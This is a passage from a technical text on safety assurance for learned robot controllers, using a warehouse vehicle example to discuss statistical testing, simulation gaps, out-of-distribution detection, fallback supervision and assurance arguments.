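The model is a Markov chain, like the one for the warehouse grid. Its states record the stage of the mission, the energy left, and the distances to the obstacle and the zones. The team used the 5,000 trials to set the probabilities of moving between states. The printed formulas appear to swap two labels. The definitions use 2 for a collision and 3 for reaching the goal, but the properties to check use them the other way round. As printed, the properties require a collision probability of at least 0.6 and a probability of reaching the goal of at most 0.1. The intended properties are a probability of at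 least 0.6 for reaching the goal and at most 0.1 for a collision, which is also how Imrie and colleagues report the results.

The model's success rate is close to that of the direct trials, but this only weakly confirms the model because both come from the same simulator. The model also leaves out speed and direction, so it does not distinguish a vehicle driving toward the obstacle from one driving away from it at the same distance.

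Random placement rarely produces starts near the obstacle, where the vehicle broke two of its limits. If the floor were 4 metres square, the ring between 0.2 and 0.3 metres from the obstacle would cover about 1% of it. Only about five of the 500 random trials would then start there, too few to change the average much. Whether this matters in service depends on the building. If the charging point is next to a pillar, every mission starts near an obstacle, and the 250 targeted trials are the relevant evidence.

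The averages also don't show how many missions broke SR2. If half the missions spent 1 timestep in the zones and the other half spent 30, the average would be 15.5 and half the missions would break the rule. In the developers' test, successful missions took about 89 timesteps on average, yet about a third of all missions ran out of energy after 250. Those vehicles were probably stuck or going in circles rather than just a little slow.

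### Is 60.2% at least 60%?

If a fraction q of n independent trials succeed, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is

q ± 1.96 √(q(1 − q)/n).

For 60.2% of 1,000 trials, this gives an interval of about 57% to 63%. The true rate could easily be 58%, which would fail SR1, so the developers' test did not establish a success rate of at least 60%. The 500 verification trials did not establish it either, since their interval is about 56% to 65%. Even a direct count of 60.4% in 5,000 trials would give an interval of 59% to 62%, which still includes rates below 60%.

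If the true rate is 60.4%, the team would need about 57,000 trials to bring the lower end of the interval up to 60%. That may be feasible in simulation, but a better controller would help more, because about 350 trials would be enough if the true rate were 65%.

The evidence for SR3 is stronger. Collisions occurred in 5.4% of 500 trials, which gives an interval of about 3% to 7%, so the collision rate with random placement is very probably below 10%.

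For the 250 starts near the obstacle, the same calculation gives an interval of about 51% to 64% for the success rate, so the drop to 57.6% could be chance. The rise in zone time from 15.5 to 23.5 timesteps looks more like a real weakness, although calculating an interval for it would require knowing how much zone time varied between missions. The collision rate was 7.6%, below the 10% limit, but its interval extends above 10%, so SR3 remains unproven for these starts.

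### No failures in 5,000 runs

Suppose the warehouse vehicle completes 5,000 independent simulated missions without a collision. If its true collision rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.06%. The engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is lower than that. For n missions without a failure, this 95% upper limit is about 3/n.

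A rate of 0.06% is one collision in about 1,700 missions, which a fleet making 200 missions a day would complete in just over a week. The engineers would need 3 million missions without a collision to bring the limit down to one in a million. A single collision in the 5,000 missions would raise the limit to about 0.095%, and after a repair the engineers would have to start counting again.

The limit applies only to missions that arise in the same way as the simulated ones. With the random placement described in the previous section, all four warehouse factors occur together in one mission in 10,000, so 5,000 missions have about a 61% chance of never including this combination. A vehicle that crashed every time the combination occurred, and at no other time, would have an overall collision rate of 0.01%, well below the limit.

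### What determinism changes

If the controller and the simulator are both deterministic, one run establishes what happens in simulation from its starting state for the length of the run. Repeating the run adds no evidence, so 5,000 runs from ten starting states establish no more than ten runs, one from each state. If the vehicle, its surroundings and the controller's memory all return to exactly the state they were in at an earlier point in the run, the simulation will repeat the same cycle forever, and the engineers can stop it there.

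*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) describes a *scenario* as a starting state and the whole sequence of disturbances that follow, such as sensor errors. Once both are fixed, the run is deterministic, even if the disturbances were generated at random. Engineers who save a failed scenario can replay it exactly and try a repaired controller on it, without relying on recorded sensor readings, which can go out of date.

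Simulation runs do not establish what happens from untested starting states. Marzari and colleagues define safety in a deterministic setting as having no path from any permitted starting state to an unsafe state. Engineers can check this by running every case if the number of cases is finite and small. On a floor of 20 by 10 metres, starting positions 10 centimetres apart, with 36 headings at each, make 720,000 cases. Adding one person, who can also stand at any of the 20,000 positions, raises the total to 14.4 billion.

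Even then, as with the collision-avoidance tables, the runs would not show whether the controller is safe from starting states between the grid points. To cover every starting state, the engineers need a formal proof of the kind described earlier. Otherwise they have to accept a probabilistic guarantee. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) takes the second approach for deterministic policies. It calls a guarantee of perfect safety impractical and aims to verify safety over a fixed number of steps with a stated tolerance for failure.

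### Choosing which runs to make

Random sampling gives a fair estimate of the overall failure rate, but most of the runs cover common situations. If each warehouse factor is independently present in 10% of runs, only about 16 of 1,600 random runs would include a blocked doorway, which requires two factors together. In *stratified sampling*, the engineers fix the number of runs for each situation. If they make 100 runs in each of the sixteen situations, 400 include a blocked doorway.

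They then have to correct for having chosen the mix. Suppose the vehicle fails in 20% of the runs with a blocked doorway and never fails otherwise. The failure rate over all 1,600 runs is 5%, but blocked doorways make up only 1% of service. If wᵢ is the share of service in situation i, and pᵢ is the failure rate there, the rate in service is

Σ wᵢ pᵢ = 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.2%.

In a second warehouse where 5% of runs meet a blocked doorway, the same test results give a rate of 1%. The engineers have to get these shares from the buildings, because the simulator only reproduces the mix they put into it.

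A *search for failures* uses earlier results to choose the next run, for example by moving a pedestrian closer after a near miss. The method of Xu and colleagues in the previous section found many more failures than random testing did. Each one proves that the controller can fail in the simulator. Because the search looks for bad cases, its share of failures can't be used as the failure rate in service. Engineers can recover that rate by *importance sampling* if they know how strongly the search favoured each case. If it chose a case 100 times as often as the case arises in service, a failure there counts as one hundredth of a failure. A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret, because it may have covered only one corner of the building and the 3/n limit doesn't apply to it.

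### A drone in the wind

In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) instead worsen the conditions step by step and measure performance at each step. This method, which they call coverage-guided perturbation testing, is part of their adaptation of STPA, the hazard analysis that Lesage and Alexander used on a robot arm. STPA needs a diagram of what controls what, but a network that turns sensor readings directly into actions has no separate parts to diagram. Senczyszyn and colleagues therefore divide the mission into phases and test the whole network in each phase.

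Their example is a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. After training it with PPO for 20 million timesteps, they tested its obstacle avoidance by starting it on one side of a tree with its target on the other. They listed the ways this could go wrong, such as reacting too late or too weakly, and flew 20 episodes in each condition. The drone succeeded in every episode in still air and in a wind of 2.25 metres per second. Its success rate fell to 95% at 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. In still air, replacing the single tree with a cluster of three reduced the success rate to 90%.

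Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, with winds up to 4.5 metres per second. Twenty episodes are too few to support this conclusion. With 20 successes out of 20, the failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, and with 19 out of 20 it could be about 22%. Even in still air, the drone came closer to the tree than the 0.25 metre minimum in their safety constraint, but they counted those flights as successes. Slides on the same project by Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025), *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, record the minimum separation as maintained in the baseline condition, and neither document explains the difference.

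The tests are more useful for finding where failures start. The sharp drop between 4.5 and 9 metres per second suggests where to test next and what to add to the training. According to the slides, training with wind raised the success rate from 55% to 95%. The team would have to repeat the other tests on the retrained drone.

Covering combinations of conditions would take far more runs. The plan gives numerical ranges for seven disturbances, including sensor noise, delays and fog. Testing each at five levels would give 78,125 combinations, or more than 1.5 million episodes at 20 per combination. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss rare cases and relies on an accurate simulator.

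### Training until the controller passes

The zero-failure calculation can also determine when to stop training. *SMC-ES* does this with a form of *statistical model checking*. It trains a controller on a set of scenarios, then tests it on new random ones. It adds any scenario in which the controller fails to the training set and repeats the cycle until a controller passes the test without a failure. Curcio and colleagues can then state, with confidence 1 − δ, that the controller fails in at most a fraction ε of scenarios.

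They set both ε and δ to 1%. A fixed-length test would then need 459 successes in a row, because 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 1%. Their verified controllers had to succeed in well over 1,000 trials.

They also tested 25 ready-made controllers from a public library, which move simulated robots such as a humanoid and a one-legged hopper. The only requirement was to stay out of unsafe states, and 19 of the 25 failed. These failures don't show that the 19 controllers were above the 1% limit, because one bad scenario is enough to fail. A controller that goes wrong in 0.5% of scenarios is within the limit, but has less than a 1% chance of getting through 1,000 in a row.

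The certificate for Curcio and colleagues' humanoid controller allows a fall in up to 1% of scenarios, although they write that the controller is guaranteed never to fall, whatever its starting state. Training it also took a lot of computation. It ran for about 17 hours on up to 1,000 processor cores, equivalent to some 10,900 hours on one core, while the conventional methods in their comparison took 5 to 20 hours with a single graphics processor.

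Repeated attempts at a test make a lucky pass more likely, as does keeping the best of many trained controllers. The final controller therefore needs a fresh test with a length fixed in advance.

Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, calculate lower and upper limits on the probability of an unsafe run. From 1,000 recorded runs, they fit two boundaries around the states that seem safe, one strict and one lenient. They treat the states between the boundaries as doubtful and train the controller further from starting states that lead to them. For a simulated four-legged robot, the limits were 11% and 41% before this extra training and 9% and 18% after it. For a cart balancing a pole, the limits fell from 21% and 48% to 10% and 15%. Ordinary further training left the upper limits above 40% in both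 tasks.

The improved controllers are still far from safe, since the lower limits mean that about one run in ten breaks the safety rules. Engineers who want only the failure rate would do better to count unsafe runs. At the same 99.9% confidence, counting them among 1,000 runs gives an interval at most about 10 percentage points wide, compared with 30 for the robot's first pair of limits. The boundaries are useful because they also indicate where the doubtful states are. Prashant and Easwaran assume that every permitted starting state is safe and that the recorded runs represent those in service.

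### A verified region of starting states

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, apply statistical model checking to a growing region of starting states. They begin with a small region that a simplified, linear model of the machine shows to be safe. They stretch the region a little in one direction, retrain the controller and test it on random starting states from the larger region. They keep the new region if the controller passes, and otherwise go back to the previous controller and try another direction. They repeat this until the region can't grow any further.

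With ε and δ again at 1%, the verified region grew to 6.14 times its original size for the cart and pole and 224 times for a quadcopter. These are ratios of volume, and the quadcopter's state has twelve dimensions while the cart and pole's has four, so both correspond to an average stretch of about 57% in each direction. None of the controllers trained with standard methods passed, although their training curves had levelled off. On the cart and pole, one of them broke the constraints in 14% of scenarios in the original region and 20% in the enlarged one.

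The guarantee is for starting states spread evenly over the region, and in twelve dimensions nearly all of those states lie near the edge. The inner half of the region, meaning the states no more than halfway from the centre to the edge, contains 1/2¹² of the volume, or about 0.02%. A controller could therefore fail from every start in the inner half and still meet a certificate that allows 1% failures. That is unlikely in practice, because successful flights from the edge pass through the middle on their way to a steady hover. But the 1% does not estimate how often the drone would fail in normal use, when it would usually start near the middle.

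### The gap between simulator and world

Some of the controllers that passed this test failed outside the simulator used to verify them. Curcio and colleagues tested the controllers from the first stage, before the verified region had grown. One could not stabilise the cart and pole when deployed. Neither of the two quadcopter controllers completed its course in Gazebo, a more detailed simulator that the drone's manufacturer had set up to resemble the real machine. The courses may have taken the quadcopter outside the small region verified at that stage, so differences between simulators may not fully explain the failures.

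The final controllers worked on the real machines, even in the wind from a powerful fan. The linear controller, which had a mathematical certificate for the simplified model, failed on the real quadcopter in the same wind. Curcio and colleagues take the size of the verified region as a sign that a controller is ready to deploy. But the final controllers also had more training than the first-stage ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the region's size.

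A simulator can be wrong about the machine, for example its brakes or sensor delay, or about the people around it. Simulated pedestrians behave as programmed, so a simulation can miss that real pedestrians learn the vehicle always stops and start cutting in front of it. Imrie and colleagues assume that their simulator captures the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly. This assumption is easy to accept because their vehicle exists only in the simulator, but they plan to repeat the study with a physical robot.

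Engineers can vary the quantities they know are uncertain. *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (Johansson, Lindmark and colleagues, 2025) simulates two robot arms passing a box between them when the box's mass and friction are unknown. The method runs the whole task once with best guesses for both and picks out the moments closest to failure. It then recalculates only those moments, for 2,304 combinations of mass and friction (48 values of each). This saves a great deal of computing, but each recalculation starts from the positions in the best-guess run, and a heavier box might already have pulled the arms somewhere else. The method also assumes the simulator is otherwise accurate, so it doesn't measure the gap between simulation and reality.

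To measure it, the engineers have to run the same cases in the simulator and in the real world. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few such pairs with many simulated runs by a method called *prediction-powered inference*. The estimate of real performance is

average simulated result + average of (real result − simulated result),

where the first average covers the large set of simulated cases and the second covers only the pairs.

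Suppose the warehouse vehicle succeeds in 90% of 10,000 simulated missions. The engineers then run 100 other missions in both the simulator and the building, and the vehicle succeeds in 90 of the simulated runs and 83 of the real ones. The correction is −7 percentage points, which lowers the estimated real success rate from 90% to 83%. If the two results differed in only nine missions, with eight successes only in the simulator and one only in the building, the 95% interval is about 77% to 89%. The 100 real missions alone would give an interval of 76% to 90%.

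That gain is modest, and it depends on the simulator being right about individual missions, because a simulator that is accurate only on average can do almost nothing to narrow the interval. If the simulated and real results had disagreed on 15 missions, 11 one way and four the other, the correction would still be −7 points, but the interval would be no narrower than with the real missions alone.

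The engineers also have to choose the pairs at random. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) draws all its cases from one distribution and selects a random subset for real trials. If the engineers picked the missions that were easiest to stage, the correction would apply only to missions like those. A single average correction can conceal a large gap in one situation, such as blocked doorways, so the engineers need pairs from that situation to measure its gap.

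Engineers can't compare simulated and real runs for the cases that worry them most, because nobody will let the vehicle drive at a person to check the simulator. A dummy on a moving platform can test the brakes and perhaps the sensors, but it can't reproduce the behavior of a person who changes their mind halfway across the aisle. The engineers still have to study how people move there.

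## Handling unlisted situations and later changes

The warehouse list has a row for every combination of door, obstacle, person and other vehicle, but the vehicle will still meet situations nobody listed. The lights may fail, a pipe may leak onto the floor, or someone may carry a ladder across the aisle above the height of the laser scanner. Engineers can prepare for such cases with a default action, a detector for unfamiliar input, and a fallback controller, each of which covers a weakness in the others.

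### Why "otherwise, stop" is not enough

The simplest provision is a last row in the table, "otherwise, stop". Like the ELSE row in PVS, it makes any table formally complete. In the warehouse table it would never apply, because the sixteen rows cover every combination of the four factors. If the lights fail in an empty aisle, the vehicle is still in s1, where its action is "proceed". An unlisted circumstance usually falls within a listed row like this, so a default action needs its own trigger.

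Stopping can also be the wrong action. A vehicle that stops in a doorway may hold a fire door open, or an automatic door may close on its load. A vehicle that stops suddenly may also be hit from behind. Suppose it is moving at 2 m/s with a forklift 1 metre behind it at the same speed. The vehicle brakes at 2 m/s² and stops in 1 metre, so the forklift has 2 metres in which to stop. If the forklift driver takes half a second to react and can brake at only 1 m/s² with a heavy load, the forklift needs 3 metres and hits the vehicle.

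*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone blown out to sea by a storm, for which landing may no longer be a sensible default. It asks developers to define a *minimum risk strategy*, which can depend on the state of the machine and its surroundings. For instance, a submersible that has sunk too deep should rise, but a car in a flash flood needs another plan because it cannot change the weather. The warehouse vehicle might creep out of a doorway before stopping at the side of the aisle. This strategy is itself a small controller, and it needs sensors that still work.

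People are slow to take over from an automated system. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers who took over an automated car needed around 35 seconds to steer it steadily. The warehouse vehicle would travel 70 metres in that time at 2 m/s. People are also poor at watching a machine that rarely needs intervention, and they lose practice at operating it. The safety argument therefore shouldn't rely on an operator to rescue a moving vehicle, though an operator can restart a stopped one.

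### Measuring the edge of the operating domain

The engineers left lighting, floor condition and load off their list, so they need to know when these change. A light meter and a load sensor can measure lighting and load directly. Hawkins and colleagues recommend a margin between the real limit and the one the machine uses. For example, a drone that can fly in winds below 15 km/h with gusts up to 20 km/h might use a single limit of 12 km/h.

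As with the stopping distances earlier, two thresholds prevent rapid switching near the edge of the tested range. If the vehicle's tests covered light levels above 100 lux, the learned controller could hand over to the fallback below 120 lux and resume control only above 150 lux.

Floor condition is harder to detect, because the vehicle may have no sensor for it. Suppose the vehicle is moving at 2.0 m/s and commands braking at 2 m/s² for a fifth of a second. Its speed should fall to 1.6 m/s, and if it falls only to 1.8, the floor is probably wet. But the vehicle can detect this only by braking, perhaps when it already needs the full stopping distance. Brief test braking at the start of each aisle would give an earlier warning, but it would miss a puddle further along.

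### Signals and thresholds for unfamiliar input

Direct measurements work only for conditions that someone thought of. For other conditions, engineers can use *out-of-distribution detection*, which compares the machine's current situation with those it encountered in training. Engineers first choose a signal for this comparison. It can be the distance from the current reading to the nearest training example, as in García and Fernández's case-based policy. It can also be the error of a model that predicts the next reading from the current reading and action, as with the braking test.

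*Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) is an early comparison of signals for switching from a learned controller to a fallback. The learned controller chose the picture quality of streamed video, and the fallback was a simple established rule. The three signals were unfamiliar network conditions, disagreement among five separately trained controllers, and disagreement among five estimates of future reward.

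In the 30 tests where training and test conditions differed, all three signals improved the average, median and worst results compared with the unguarded controller. Disagreement among controllers worked least well, and its average result was worse than choosing the quality at random. Rotman and colleagues suspect that the five controllers had learned different good policies and so disagreed even in familiar conditions, which forced a lax threshold. In familiar conditions, every guarded version beat the simple rule, but the guarded versions sometimes switched needlessly and so did worse than the unguarded controller.

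The second step is to set the threshold. Engineers have few or no examples of the unfamiliar events they want to catch, so they usually set it from normal runs, for example at the score that 99% of normal readings stay below. The other 1% cause false alarms, about 180 an hour for a vehicle that makes five decisions a second. Getting only one false alarm per eight-hour shift would require a rate of one in 144,000 decisions, and the engineers would need records of many normal shifts to set that threshold.

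Requiring several alarms in a row before responding can reduce false alarms, an approach Rotman and colleagues used. Waiting for three consecutive alarms delays the response by two decisions, or 0.4 seconds, during which the vehicle travels another 80 centimetres.

An alarm also means only that the input is unfamiliar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings, which may raise alarms under a black ceiling even though the colour doesn't affect its task. A missed error is more dangerous than a needless alarm. If the controller learned the wrong action for a situation it met often in training, the input is familiar and nothing about it would trigger an alarm.

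### Did the alarm come in time?

In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) measured how far detection could prevent accidents. They trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and move it to a target, then changed the task in five ways. An accident meant the box fell to the floor, or fell more than 10 centimetres onto the table. They set the thresholds of three detectors at the 99% level on normal runs.

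For every accident, they replayed the run and switched to a fallback earlier and earlier until the accident no longer happened. The fallback was to stop moving the arm. This gave them the last moment at which an alarm would have been useful.

| Change | Tasks completed out of 100 | Runs with an accident | Accidents the fallback could prevent | Caught in time by the best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
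| None | 99 | 0 | – | – |
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 14 | 52 | 51 | 98% |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 82 | 30 | 30 | 43% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 56 | 36 | 32 | 81% |
| Box near the edge of the table | 89 | 12 | 11 | 92% |
| Box moving at a constant speed | 44 | 68 | 27 | 32% |

Task success is a poor measure of safety. With the heavy box, the arm completed 82 tasks but had accidents in 30 runs, so in at least 12 runs it dropped the box and still finished the task. The detectors performed poorly on the heavy box because it looks normal until the arm interacts with it. With the moving box, the fallback was the main problem. Even a perfectly timed alarm could have prevented only 27 of the 68 accidents, probably because the box kept moving towards the edge after the arm stopped.

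The three detectors had almost the same average AUROC, 0.89 or 0.90. AUROC, the usual measure in machine learning, is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to an abnormal step than to a normal one. When Haider and colleagues counted only alarms that came in time, the average detection rates were 52%, 55% and 65%. The false-alarm rates were between 81% and 85%. An alarm counted as false if there was no accident for it to prevent, even if the box had changed, so many of these alarms correctly detected a change but were unnecessary.

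How early the fallback had to take over also varied by hazard. The average was about 10 steps before the accident when the box was near the edge, and about 20 when the box was moving. A warehouse team therefore can't use the warning time from the easiest hazard for all of them.

### Fifteen detectors on the same faults

More recent detectors do better on average, but they still take time. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared 15 detectors on six simulated tasks, including a moon landing, a walking humanoid and an arcade game. They trained ten controllers for each task and introduced faults such as noisy sensors and a stuck motor.

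With thresholds that gave alarms on about 5% of normal steps, the average delay between a fault and the first alarm ranged from 11 steps for the fastest detector to 225 for the slowest. With thresholds that caught 95% of abnormal steps, the detectors gave false alarms on 13% to 83% of normal steps. The detector with the lowest false-alarm rate compared two models, one predicting the next state and the other working backwards. A version with only the forward model raised the alarm about two steps sooner, and Mittag and colleagues recommend this simpler version.

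Averaging the score over 20 steps instead of using each step alone raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 for faults of medium strength, but lengthened the detection delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. Late sensor readings were especially hard to detect because an old reading can look normal. The AUROC for them was only about 0.68 on two of the tasks (0.5 is no better than guessing). The warehouse engineers should check the time stamps on the readings instead of relying on a detector to catch late ones.

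Mittag and colleagues also found that detector scores often drift during a run even when nothing is wrong. When they compared later scores with earlier ones in fault-free runs, eight of the 15 detectors appeared to detect a fault, so an assessor should compare scores from the same point in normal and faulty runs. For three of the four faults in the main comparison, the researchers altered recordings after the runs had finished, so the controllers never reacted to those faults. The results are evidence about detection but don't show whether the alarms would have prevented accidents.

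### Handing control to a fallback and back

A common design, called *Simplex*, combines a learned controller with a simpler, verified fallback and a supervisor that switches between them. The fallback keeps control for a while, whereas the shield described earlier replaces single actions. The supervisor has to switch while the fallback can still succeed.

After the fallback returns control, the learned controller may lead the machine straight back into the state that triggered the fallback, and the two controllers could alternate forever. Heydari Shahna, Kim and Mattila (2026), in *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL*, set out conditions that would rule this out. Their machine is a 6,000 kg mobile robot driving to a goal.

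They state the operating limits as ranges for four quantities: distance to the goal, the angle between the robot's heading and the goal, forward speed and turning speed. A grid divides these ranges into cells, and the frozen learned controller takes one fixed action in each cell. The proposed check begins with all the cells. It keeps a cell only if, from every state in it and under every permitted disturbance, the next state does one of the following:

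- reaches the goal
- lies in another kept cell and shows enough progress
- lies in a region where the fallback has its own certificate

Deleting one cell can make its neighbours fail the check, so the check repeats until it deletes no more cells. The remaining cells form the certified region for the learned controller.

If 640 of 1,000 equal cells remain, the certified region covers 64% of the stated domain. Heydari Shahna and colleagues write that "full operating-domain coverage is not implied", and their method may return no certificate. The controller still has an action in each of the 360 deleted cells, so action coverage is complete even though certified coverage is only 64%. The four quantities do not describe people or obstacles. If someone steps in front of the robot, all four stay the same, and the certificate gives no protection.

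The supervisor returns control only when four conditions hold. The robot must be in a kept cell. Its state and the fallback's current mode must together lie in a region certified for return. The fallback must have been in control for a minimum time and have made enough progress to offset a "debt".

The debt arises because the supervisor checks a learned action only after the robot has taken it. Let V measure how far the robot is from completing its task. A bad learned action can raise V by up to Δ before the fallback takes over. The fallback must then lower V by at least δ from its value at the takeover, where δ is greater than Δ. Each full cycle therefore reduces V at takeover by at least δ − Δ. If V can never exceed 20, δ is 5 and Δ is 2, then V at takeover falls by at least 3 each cycle, so the fallback can take over at most seven times.

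The robot reached the goal in all 20 simulated runs with the debt rule and in 18 of 20 without it. The learned controller alone also succeeded in all 20, so this comparison doesn't show that supervision helped the robot complete its task. On the real robot, the fallback took over eight times in 24 trials and returned control each time. Those trials tested the switching, but Heydari Shahna and colleagues did not verify the certificate's conditions for the real robot, so the certificate's guarantee applies to it only if those conditions hold.

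### Changes after release

A certificate or test result applies to a particular combination of controller, machine and surroundings. When one of these changes, engineers need to know which evidence depends on it.

| Change | What the engineers can keep | What they need to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | The list of situations, the safe actions, and proofs for a separate shield | Checks of every binding, robustness tests, closed-loop proofs and trials, and the detector's fitting and threshold |
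| New processor or software library | The list and the weights | Replay on the new set-up, timing tests, and checks of near-ties |
| New brakes, motors or tyres | The action for each reading | Stopping distances, the shield's formula, the simulator model, and closed-loop proofs and trials |
| New or moved sensor | The weights and the arithmetic | Recordings of each situation, robustness tests, the detector, and comparisons between simulator and building |
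| New building or working conditions | Results about the vehicle's arithmetic | The list, the share of each situation in service, assumptions about people, trials, and the minimum risk strategy |

Because retraining can change any binding, a version with new weights has to pass all the old test cases again. The detector also needs new data. Mittag and colleagues fitted and calibrated their detectors separately for every controller, because each controller visits different states. An old detector could repeatedly raise false alarms on a new route that is safe.

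With new brakes, the vehicle may hit a pallet because it takes longer to stop, even if every replayed reading produces the same action as before. A sensor change can instead alter the network's inputs. If a technician mounts the camera 10 centimetres higher, the network receives different images of the same aisle, and nobody has checked its actions for them.

When the vehicle moves to a new building, the engineers have to review the list of situations before testing, because the building may have ramps, visiting children or more blocked doorways. Repeating the old tests would only confirm the vehicle's actions in the old situations. Checking the hash of its weights would not detect these differences either, because the move changes nothing inside the vehicle and the hash still matches the approved version.

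Some changes happen without anyone deciding to make them. Hodge and colleagues mention sensor mountings that wear and start to vibrate. They also contrast a sudden lighting failure in a warehouse with slow changes, such as plants growing around a farm robot. A slow change may never push any single reading over the threshold, so the engineers should also compare whole weeks of readings with those from the original tests.

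### The log of erroneous behaviour

A *log of erroneous behaviour* records each time the controller did something wrong or nearly did. For the warehouse vehicle, a useful entry includes the sensor readings, the controller's memory, its action, the weight and software versions, the detector's score, and what happened next. The engineers should also log every fallback takeover and every false alarm.

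Suppose the log shows 14 takeovers in a month, nine of them late in the afternoon beside the loading door. The engineers replay the readings and find that the network responds to low sunlight on the floor as if it were an obstacle. They add "low sun" as a factor, which doubles the list to 32 situations, then check the binding for each new row and test it. If they retrain the network, they must also recheck the old rows.

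Hodge and colleagues recommend doing this kind of analysis after the event, then updating the training data, the description of the operating domain and the safety evidence. They add that the machine should log violations of its safety requirements, because these can invalidate the safety case.

The log is biased towards problems that the vehicle or its staff noticed. If someone jumps clear of a vehicle that never detected them, the vehicle may record an uneventful trip, so people need an easy way to report near misses. The engineers also need the number of missions, because 14 takeovers in 200 missions call for a different response than 14 in 6,000. After a takeover, the engineers can't observe what the learned controller would have done next and can only estimate it in a simulator.

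### Freezing the controller or letting it learn

Bragg and Habli propose a safety argument for a controller that keeps learning in service. The argument has to show that the current configuration is safe, that the controller can change safely to a new configuration, and that it can otherwise move safely to a fail-safe state. They think the argument may have to change along with the controller, in response to warning signs from operation and without waiting for accidents. They also raise the possibility that the system could update its own safety case, which they call highly contentious.

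They argue for learning because restrictions can make a controller less safe. A controller barred from trying certain actions might not discover that one of them is the safest. They suggest using a simulated environment, where mistakes harm nobody, but acknowledge that simulation differs from the real world.

The opposing practice is to freeze the weights before release. Haider and colleagues assume this in their experiments, and Heydari Shahna and colleagues' certificate requires it. Freezing ensures that the installed controller is the same as the tested one, but its surroundings can still change, so people still need to update its assurance argument as the log grows.

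Freezing the weights has a practical advantage for the warehouse. If the fleet completes 200 missions a day and updates its weights after each one, it uses 200 different controllers a day, and a test of 5,000 missions would apply to only one of them. With frozen weights, the developers can train a new version from the field records, check it while the old version keeps working, and install it at a planned time. The vehicles then adapt more slowly, and the engineers may have to close an aisle or lower the speed limit until the new version is installed.

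Learning in service is easier to justify when the controller runs behind a shield, because the shield's proof doesn't depend on the controller's weights. Any requirement the proof doesn't cover, such as a limit on average time near people, would still need new evidence after each update. To replay an accident, engineers would also need the exact weights the vehicle was using at the time.

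## Assembling and judging the assurance argument

The warehouse engineers now have a list of situations, a table of actions, replay logs, a proof about a shield, simulation results and a fallback. To argue for letting the vehicle near people, they have to write down what each item supports and how the items fit together. An assessor then decides whether to believe the argument.

### One argument for the warehouse vehicle

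Suppose a network with frozen weights, running behind a shield, controls a vehicle in one warehouse. The top claim is that the controller is acceptably safe in its operating domain. The engineers define the domain as the ground floor, with more than 100 lux of light, loads under 200 kg and only adults on foot. They agree with the warehouse's owner that "acceptably safe" means the vehicle meets two limits. It must never drive into a person moving at 2 m/s or less, and it may hit a rack or pallet on at most one mission in 1,000.

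The engineers draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, using the symbols from the first section. They put both definitions beside the top claim as context, and the strategy below it is to argue over every moment the vehicle is in service. Arrows with solid heads mean "supported by" and lead down to the sub-claims, while arrows with hollow heads lead to context. Each branch ends in a circle, called a solution, that names a piece of evidence such as a test report. Ovals hold assumptions (marked A) or justifications (marked J).

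| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Strongest doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The list of situations is adequate | Hazard analysis, staff interviews, a month of recordings from the building, a written reason for every factor left out | Light and load stay within limits that the vehicle measures | Some factor matters and nobody thought of it |
| 2. Every listed situation has an action | Inspection of the output step, which always picks one of four actions | The software does not crash or hang | An untrained network would pass too |
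| 3. The action is repeatable | Replay on the installed processor under load; 300 independent readings from each situation, all with the same action | The recordings represent the people, clothing and light in the building | Up to 1% of readings could still lead to another action |
| 4. The actions are safe in the closed loop | Proof for the shield; 5,000 simulated and 3,000 supervised real missions without a collision | People move at 2 m/s or less, and the brakes achieve the rate in the formula | The floor may get wetter than any the engineers measured |
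| 5. The vehicle handles circumstances outside the list | Light and load sensors, detector tests that count only timely alarms, fallback trials | At least one sensor responds to the change | An unlisted hazard may look familiar |
| 6. The controller in service is the one the engineers assessed | A hash check at every start-up, records of changes to hardware, software and building | Staff report the changes they make | Moving a rack does not alter the hash |

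People who say that a controller "covers every situation" can often support only claim 2, which contributes the least to the argument. The engineers still need claim 2, because claims 3 and 4 are about the controller's action in each situation, so there has to be one.

Claim 3 is weaker than it looks. At five decisions a second, a different action on 1% of readings would mean one every 20 seconds. The engineers can accept this only if the shield makes the different action harmless, so claim 3 depends on the proof in claim 4.

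The evidence for claim 4 includes 3,000 real missions because fewer would not support the agreed limit on hitting racks, which is 0.1% of missions. The 5,000 simulated missions put the collision rate below 0.06%, but only in the simulator. A hundred real missions without a collision would put the real rate below about 3%, and 3,000 would put it below 0.1%. A fleet that makes 200 missions a day would need 15 days to complete the 3,000, with someone ready to stop each vehicle.

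### The gap between the claims

The strategy assumes that the six claims together are enough. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote argument templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, call the reason for such a step a *side claim*. They acknowledge that people often omit side claims to keep an outline short, but a real case, they say, needs them.

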